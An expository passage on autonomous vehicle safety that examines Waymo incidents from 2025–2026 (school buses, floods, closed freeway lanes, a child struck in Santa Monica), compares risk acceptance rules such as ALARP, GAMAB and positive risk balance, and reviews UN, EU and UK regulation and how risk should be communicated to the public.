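Every American state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on a two-lane road without a median (Education Week, 2026). On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

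Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing to NHTSA that covers 3,067 vehicles. The software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a bus might calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. According to Waymo, the rule had not caused this behaviour before the release.

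This is a good example of harm from an interaction between parts that each make sense alone. Perhaps nobody at Waymo predicted the interaction, but a stopped school bus is an obvious test case. Uber's operators already had a tablet for logging events of interest in 2018, and the NTSB gives a stopped school bus as an example of such an event. A team can repeat a school bus test after every change to the prediction software without knowing what might go wrong. Waymo's filing does not describe its tests before the release, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo left this test out or ran it without finding the fault.

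Waymo found the problem within weeks through its monitoring. Its engineers noticed an increase in such events and identified the cause in October, and the company updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo believed the updated cars performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

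That explanation does not cover an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The person who was supposed to resolve the software's uncertainty made the error, so correcting the priority rule could not have prevented it. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which suggests that human drivers often break this law too.

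The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. The January incident happened at 7.55 on a Monday morning, so at least one car was still operating during school travel hours.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The first update did not end the problem, although a larger fleet and closer attention from schools may explain part of the increase.

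### Floods and closed freeway lanes, 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles, the earliest built in March 2022. The weakness may therefore have gone unnoticed for four years.

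Waymo had foreseen floods, since its software could recognise one, but the response it chose for faster roads failed. Stopping on those roads is also dangerous, which may be why the car was designed to continue, but the filing contains no explanation.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. In May it was still developing a permanent remedy. Such restrictions can work quickly, but they depend on knowing in advance which roads might flood.

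Closed freeway lanes were harder to deal with. The first two rows of this table come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the others come from *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's account of the later filings.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **11 and 19 April** | In six incidents, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix. | Freeway restrictions until Waymo has improved its handling of closures |
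| **18 May** | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. | New restrictions, a recall of 3,871 vehicles and a software update, complete on 29 June |
| **1 October to 6 November** | Eight cars enter closed lanes. | New restrictions on 6 November |
| **9 November** | Three more cars enter a construction zone. | Further restrictions and a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

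California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the new recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo could have foreseen the condition before April, because the Phoenix closures were planned in advance, and after April it had the condition in its own records. The company attributed the May incidents partly to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, so cars trying to avoid something else could enter a closed lane. As with the school buses, the software put a reasonable aim ahead of a more important one.

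None of the freeway incidents in October and November caused a collision. Waymo did not report in its filing how many construction zones the cars handled correctly, so the failure rate is unknown. Even so, repeated incidents after each remedy are good evidence that Waymo had not understood the problem well enough to judge when it had solved it.

### A child between queuing cars

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) first described her as running out from behind a double-parked SUV. However, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, video later showed that she had got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and the one ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before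 it hit her.

This closely resembles Nolte and colleagues' hypothetical case of a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for that case, a car needs about 6 metres to stop from 17 mph and less than 3 metres from 10 mph.

Anyone could have foreseen that a child might run into the road outside a school while parents were dropping children off, though nobody could have known that this child would do so at that moment. Whether 17 mph was slow enough depends partly on how much risk people will accept in return for faster travel. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations.

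### Unforeseeable or unaddressed

The record supports a different judgement for each case.

| Case | Where the doubt lay | Status of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Tempe** | The system, which discarded movement history, and the argument, which relied on an attentive operator | Foreseen and badly handled |
| **Cruise, first impact** | The environment | Perhaps unforeseen |
| **Cruise, dragging** | The observations, and the argument that pulling over was safe | Foreseeable and unaddressed |
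| **School buses** | The system, and the argument that a new release and a remote assistant were reliable | Foreseen and badly handled |
| **Flooded road** | The system's response | Foreseen, perhaps judged rare |
| **Closed freeway lanes** | The observations and the system | Foreseen and badly handled |
| **Santa Monica** | The environment | Foreseen, with some risk unavoidable |

Only the first Cruise impact resembles the earlier electric scooter case, which the designers had never imagined. Some residual risk is unavoidable in an open context, but a particular accident may still have been avoidable.

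Whether a condition was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. "A pedestrian in the road" is always foreseeable, while "a pedestrian whom another car has just thrown into the lane" almost never is. A company defending itself will prefer the narrow description, and its critics will prefer the broad one. It is fairer to ask whether developers could have justified a preventive measure before the accident, without knowing its details. At Tempe, they could have justified keeping an object's history when its label changes. In Santa Monica, they could have justified a lower speed near the school, though people can reasonably disagree about how low.

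The same test applies to a collision on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes. A police officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. The exact sequence may have been new to Waymo, but the software had lost information it still needed, much as Uber's had eight years earlier. Developers could have required it to retain a stop signal until the officer cancelled it. Waymo finished updating its cars in November 2026.

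A safeguard can also fail because too many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand, and one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), whose figures need confirmation from a better source. Stopping may be reasonable for one car that cannot interpret a junction, but a power cut affects every car in the area. Power cuts are common enough in cities that a safety case should consider many cars stopping at once.

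Cases like these cannot show how much of the total risk comes from poor engineering. Investigators write reports about crashes and violations, so a car that handles something unfamiliar well usually leaves no public record. Waymo appears often partly because it has by far the largest driverless fleet in the United States. Investigators may also miss causes that neither they nor the designers have thought of.

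Companies rarely publish their full safety cases, which makes it harder to locate the original mistake. In its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo left the cause field blank, although it explained some causes elsewhere. Outsiders can tell that the car in San Antonio slowed down when it should have stopped, but not whether Waymo had compared the dangers of stopping and continuing and misjudged them, or had never compared them. In the first case the company needs better risk estimates, and in the second it needs a better way to find gaps in its argument.

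## How much residual risk is accepted, and who decides

A company that knows its cars' failure rate exactly still has to decide whether that rate is low enough. Accident reports may show that a danger was foreseeable, but not how much of it people should accept. Engineers use an acceptance criterion to decide this. *Risk Management Core* uses such criteria to define unreasonable risk, and treats "acceptable", "tolerable" and "reasonable" as synonyms. The industry's usual promise of an "absence of unreasonable risk" therefore means little until somebody has chosen a criterion.

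### Four acceptance rules

Most criteria follow one of four rules:

- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), from British safety law, requires a company to take every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.
- GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, comes from the railways. A new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.
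- Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), also a railway rule, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15. The rule puts this at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add at most 5% to it, or one death a year per 100,000 people.
- Positive risk balance requires automated cars to do less harm than human drivers.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the last rule to a German government ethics commission. In 2017 the commission wrote that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving, and that, if they do, technologically unavoidable residual risks are acceptable.

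In an invented example, a company wants to run 1,000 driverless taxis in a city of 500,000 people. The taxis would cover 100 million kilometres a year, and the company's best estimate is 0.5 deaths a year. Over the same distance, the city's human drivers average one death, and its existing taxis, which have professional drivers and newer cars, average 0.4. An extra radar would cost €500 per car each year and halve the deaths. The city values preventing a death at €3 million.

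The company is unsure of its estimate, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.2. The table shows whether the taxis pass each rule without the radar.

| Rule | 0.05 deaths a year | 0.5 deaths a year | 1.2 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALARP** | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| **GAMAB, against existing taxis** | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| **MEM** | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Positive risk balance, against all human drivers** | Pass | Pass | Fail |

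On the best estimate, the taxis pass two rules and fail two. They are safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the taxis they would replace. They fail ALARP because the radar would cost €500,000 a year and prevent 0.25 deaths, or €2 million per death prevented. If the true figure is 0.05, the radar costs €20 million per death prevented, and the company can reasonably leave it out.

The taxis pass MEM because 0.5 deaths a year among 500,000 people is an average risk of one in a million, a tenth of the limit. But this assumes that everyone shares the risk equally. If a fifth of the deaths were among 1,000 street cleaners who work at night, each cleaner would face a risk of one in 10,000 a year, ten times the limit.

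Under positive risk balance and GAMAB, the result depends on whether the assessor uses the best or the pessimistic estimate of the car's failure rate, and neither rule specifies which. Uncertainty about the death rate under human driving also affects the result. MEM has a fixed limit, so only uncertainty about the car matters, and in a large city even the pessimistic estimate is far below that limit.

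Under ALARP, more doubt usually justifies more precautions. If the three figures are equally likely, the expected number of deaths is 0.58 a year and the cost of the radar falls to about €1.7 million per death prevented. ALARP is also the only one of the four that requires further improvement from a car that is already safer than human drivers.

None of these calculations include hazards that nobody has thought of. A company can still use ALARP to justify a general precaution, such as a lower speed, because the precaution's benefit does not depend on identifying the hazard.

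### What companies and standards specify

Waymo uses the "unreasonable risk" formula. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes internal reviews in which the company decides whether its cars are ready for a new deployment, based partly on performance metrics it chooses. After release, Waymo monitors whether the cars meet those metrics, and it moves into new environments when its methods "support a determination of readiness". American federal rules let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so outside approval comes mainly from states that require permits, such as California.

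UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, prescribes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must contain, according to *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022). *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that the standard also attaches safety performance indicators to parts of the safety case. The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, published in 2024, supplies argument templates for writing such a case. UL 4600 does not set a threshold for acceptable risk, so a company that follows it still has to choose an acceptance rule and justify the choice.

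### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted the same requirements in two votes, once as UN Regulation No. 185 and once as a Global Technical Regulation, because countries belong to two separate agreements on vehicle rules. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official told the news agency AFP he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

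Both sets of rules require a safety case. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, also requires a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after release. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes the UN Regulation's safety case as structured, with claims, arguments and evidence. The general standard it quotes requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

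The rules demand freedom from unreasonable risk, so they allow some risk to remain. Manufacturers largely decide how to show that their cars match the careful driver. A summary of UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which was still a draft in mid-2026, calls that driver a "general concept". Manufacturers have to explain how they apply it, and may compare their cars with data on human drivers, with a list of good driving behaviours, or both. The draft favours no approach. This flexibility suits a new technology, but two companies could reach different conclusions about the same car.

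Individual countries still decide whether to allow driverless cars on public roads, even when the cars have approval under the UN rules, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### European Union law

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. This definition combines positive risk balance with GAMAB. In the invented city, an assessor would probably have to compare the driverless taxis with ordinary taxis, which have the lower death rate.

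The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of technology. The suggested figure, given in a footnote, is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 30 km/h, this is one death in 300 million kilometres, close to the British average of one in 192 million miles (309 million kilometres). A service averaging 15 km/h could meet the same figure with one death in 150 million kilometres, twice as many per kilometre.

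Developers cannot show by driving before release that a vehicle will average 10 million hours between deaths. One rule requires driving three times the average distance between failures without a failure, which, applied to hours, means 30 million hours without a death. The European Union has limited registrations to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year, and that many vehicles driving around the clock would need more than two years.

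The regulation therefore relies heavily on documents. The manufacturer must supply a safety concept and a supporting argument, which together come close to a safety case. Officials spot-check whether the argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the company has put it into practice. The application form has an entry for "uncertainty of the results" but sets no limit on that uncertainty. Once officials are satisfied, the law treats the residual risk as acceptable for the vehicle's entry into service, while the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

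In one case, the regulation states fairly exactly what risk may remain. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car that starts at 50 km/h may therefore still hit her at 30 km/h. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the earlier example of a pedestrian between parked cars, it needs about 12 metres to lose that much speed. If she steps out 5 metres ahead, the car can meet this weaker requirement only if it has already slowed down.

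The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds rules for cars that park themselves, as a step towards approving them in unlimited numbers. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users in their path, including people who cross suddenly. This stricter duty is realistic because car parks allow very low speeds, and it shows how much the acceptable risk depends on the operational design domain.

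Using past accidents as a benchmark for cars also has a drawback, because road safety is supposed to improve. In its comments on the draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for criteria stricter than the recent accident record for the same service or area. The final text only requires manufacturers to take existing data into account.

### The careful and competent driver in Britain

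Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law on 20 May 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a car that can travel autonomously, "safely and legally", according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. To judge this, the minister must consider a statement of safety principles. The statement aims to ensure that authorised cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and will make Britain's roads safer overall.

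These aims can give different results. Suppose that drunk, tired and distracted drivers cover 5% of the distance but account for 40% of deaths. The remaining drivers then have a death rate 37% below the average. A car 20% safer than average would make the roads safer but would still be less safe than a careful driver.

The UK Government published a draft of the principles in June 2026, and the consultation was due to close on 9 September. The draft sets the standard at that of a careful and competent driver, and the government argues that a higher standard would delay the cars and their benefits. It rejects a numerical target because early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and because British crash data are unreliable in some places. Officials would instead judge how the car behaves, such as whether it anticipates hazards, obeys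 traffic rules and adapts to the weather.

The government believes that if each car behaves carefully and competently, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers, but this is itself an assumption. A short driving test works tolerably well for human learners because examiners can assume they have a general understanding of the world. But a car may drive perfectly for an hour and still classify an unusual trailer as open road.

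In Britain, the safety case is part of type approval, for which the government expects to apply the UN Regulation. In the consultation, the government accepts that expecting no collisions at all would be unrealistic. Most of the remaining doubt is left to later monitoring, and the minister must publish a report on the fleet's performance every year.

### The dispute over net risk

All three legal systems use human drivers as their main comparison, and companies often treat fewer deaths overall as sufficient grounds for release. Koopman and Widen consider this "positive risk balance" necessary but insufficient. In one of their examples, automated cars halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the remaining deaths are caused by cars rolling through stop signs.

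The stop-sign example is partly about negligence law, which requires people to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would take. A human driver who runs a stop sign and kills someone cannot defend herself by citing 20 years of safe driving. Koopman and Widen want similar limits on the behaviour of a "computer driver".

They also expect regulators to act against an unreasonably dangerous feature even if the car is safer overall. The American investigation of Waymo over stopped school buses supports this, because the company's overall injury record was far better than human drivers'.

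Koopman and Widen also object that a safety improvement may come from newer cars rather than from the software driving them. Suppose an older fleet of human-driven cars has 100 crashes over some distance. Over the same distance, new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80 when people drive them and 90 when a computer does. The company can claim a 10% improvement on the older fleet, although the new cars crash 12.5% more often with its software than with human drivers. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy and think people may see the claim as a misrepresentation. They cite an analysis of a driver-supervised automation feature whose early adopters had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off. A large risk subsidy is unlikely for Waymo, because its cars also did much better than recent human-driven models in the Swiss Re insurance study.

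The main argument for relying on net risk is that delaying deployment also leads to deaths. In a hypothetical country with 3,000 road deaths a year, automated cars that took over a tenth of all driving and were 20% safer than people would prevent 60 deaths a year, so waiting three years for better proof would mean 180 more deaths. Some writers conclude that a 10% improvement is enough. In a long-term version of the argument, even an initial increase in deaths is acceptable because the technology would mature sooner.

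Whether early release saves lives on average depends on how sure the authorities are that the cars are safer than human drivers. If the cars might instead be twice as dangerous, causing 300 extra deaths a year, then releasing them for a fixed period does more good than harm only if the chance that they are safer exceeds 83%. The required chance is lower if the authorities would notice the danger and stop the release quickly. The argument against delay is therefore much stronger for a gradual release with close monitoring than for a rapid national one.

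Extra conditions do not always cause delay. A rule that cars must stop at stop signs costs little, and a company can test for it within days. Koopman and Widen expect people to object to repeated harm that a company could prevent at reasonable cost, whatever the net effect on safety, which is close to the reasoning behind ALARP. Their argument is weaker where a fix would take years, because people would keep dying in crashes with human drivers in the meantime.

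Public opinion gives no clear threshold. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey in which a car four to five times as safe as a human driver was tolerable, but broad acceptance required one a hundred times as safe. Part of that margin would also cover errors in comparing the car with human drivers, such as a mismatch in road types. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest.

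### Who bears the risk and who benefits

Cars also distribute risk through ordinary driving decisions. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) gives an example from a Google patent. A car waiting behind a large truck cannot see the traffic light but could move into the left lane for a better view. The software scores each possible bad outcome by multiplying its severity by its probability. A collision with an oncoming vehicle has a severity of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, so it scores 2. The car moves if the better view is worth more than the combined risks.

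Somebody has to choose the 20,000, and the sum of such scores does not show who would be hurt. The passengers gain the most from a faster trip, but a cyclist in the left lane may bear much of the risk.

The same problem arises for a whole fleet. Suppose that 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year, and that automated cars change these figures to 40 and 30. Total deaths fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths rise by half. This outcome is a success under a positive risk balance, but it breaks a recommendation from the European Commission's 2020 ethics report, which Koopman and Widen cite, that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm. The ethics report also suggests that automated cars should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities, for example by giving cyclists more room than human drivers do.

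The European Commission's 2022 regulation prohibits a car from ranking people by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering someone, and from putting its occupants' lives above those of people outside. Manufacturers must also show that risk does not increase, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. A manufacturer therefore cannot offset extra deaths at pedestrian crossings against fewer on motorways if it treats the crossings as a separate scenario.

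The British draft is worded less strictly. Under its sixth principle, manufacturers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which could permit a small increase. Elsewhere in the consultation, the government says that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group.

It is also harder to prove that every group is protected than to prove that total deaths are lower. Kalra and Paddock's figure for deaths of all kinds was 275 million miles without a death. If wheelchair users account for 1% of deaths, the equivalent figure for them is 27.5 billion miles without a wheelchair user's death. An assessor will have to rely on other evidence, such as tests of how well the detector recognises wheelchairs in rain and at night, and the smaller a group is, the more its protection depends on somebody having thought to run such tests.

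Early release also exposes people who share the road with the first cars to extra danger, while the lessons learned are meant to benefit road users years later. Koopman and Widen call this ethically controversial, partly because the later benefits may never arrive.

### What to tell the people exposed

Informing pedestrians about the risks of driverless cars lets them object before a decision and hold the minister or company responsible afterwards. It is not the same as obtaining their consent, because they cannot decline to share a street with the cars. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) treats communicating risk as part of the release process for prototypes, and the reasons for doing so are at least as strong for a commercial fleet.

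A single figure would mislead people when the risk is uncertain. The company in the taxi example could advertise its cars as "twice as safe as human drivers" based on its best estimate, but its evidence is also compatible with the cars being 20% more dangerous. An honest company would tell people that it expects one death in 200 million kilometres, that the true rate could be as high as one in 83 million, and that human drivers in the city average one in 100 million. It would also report the distance driven so far and the number of serious crashes, because a short distance without a serious crash is weak evidence of safety.

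Doubts that nobody can measure belong in a separate list in the notice. The list could include the facts that the cars have never driven in snow, that they have driven only a million kilometres with the latest software, and that the company cannot rule out hazards it has not thought of.

Figures alone may not help people much. In workshops commissioned by the British government, participants described careful driving in terms of behaviour, not statistics, and often found "careful and competent" ambiguous. They would probably learn more from being told that the cars slow down beside parked vehicles because they cannot detect a child behind a van. The consultation also cites a finding that messages about safety features win more support than messages about human error. A notice that listed only safety features might win support, but it would leave out what people most need to know.

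People also need to know who made the decision, which acceptance rule it followed and what would reverse it. Much of this is hard to obtain now. Under the European regulation, manufacturers keep the confidential safety analysis themselves and only have to let officials inspect it. Authorities could still publish the acceptance criteria and the entry on the uncertainty of the results, since publishing them need not reveal how the software works.
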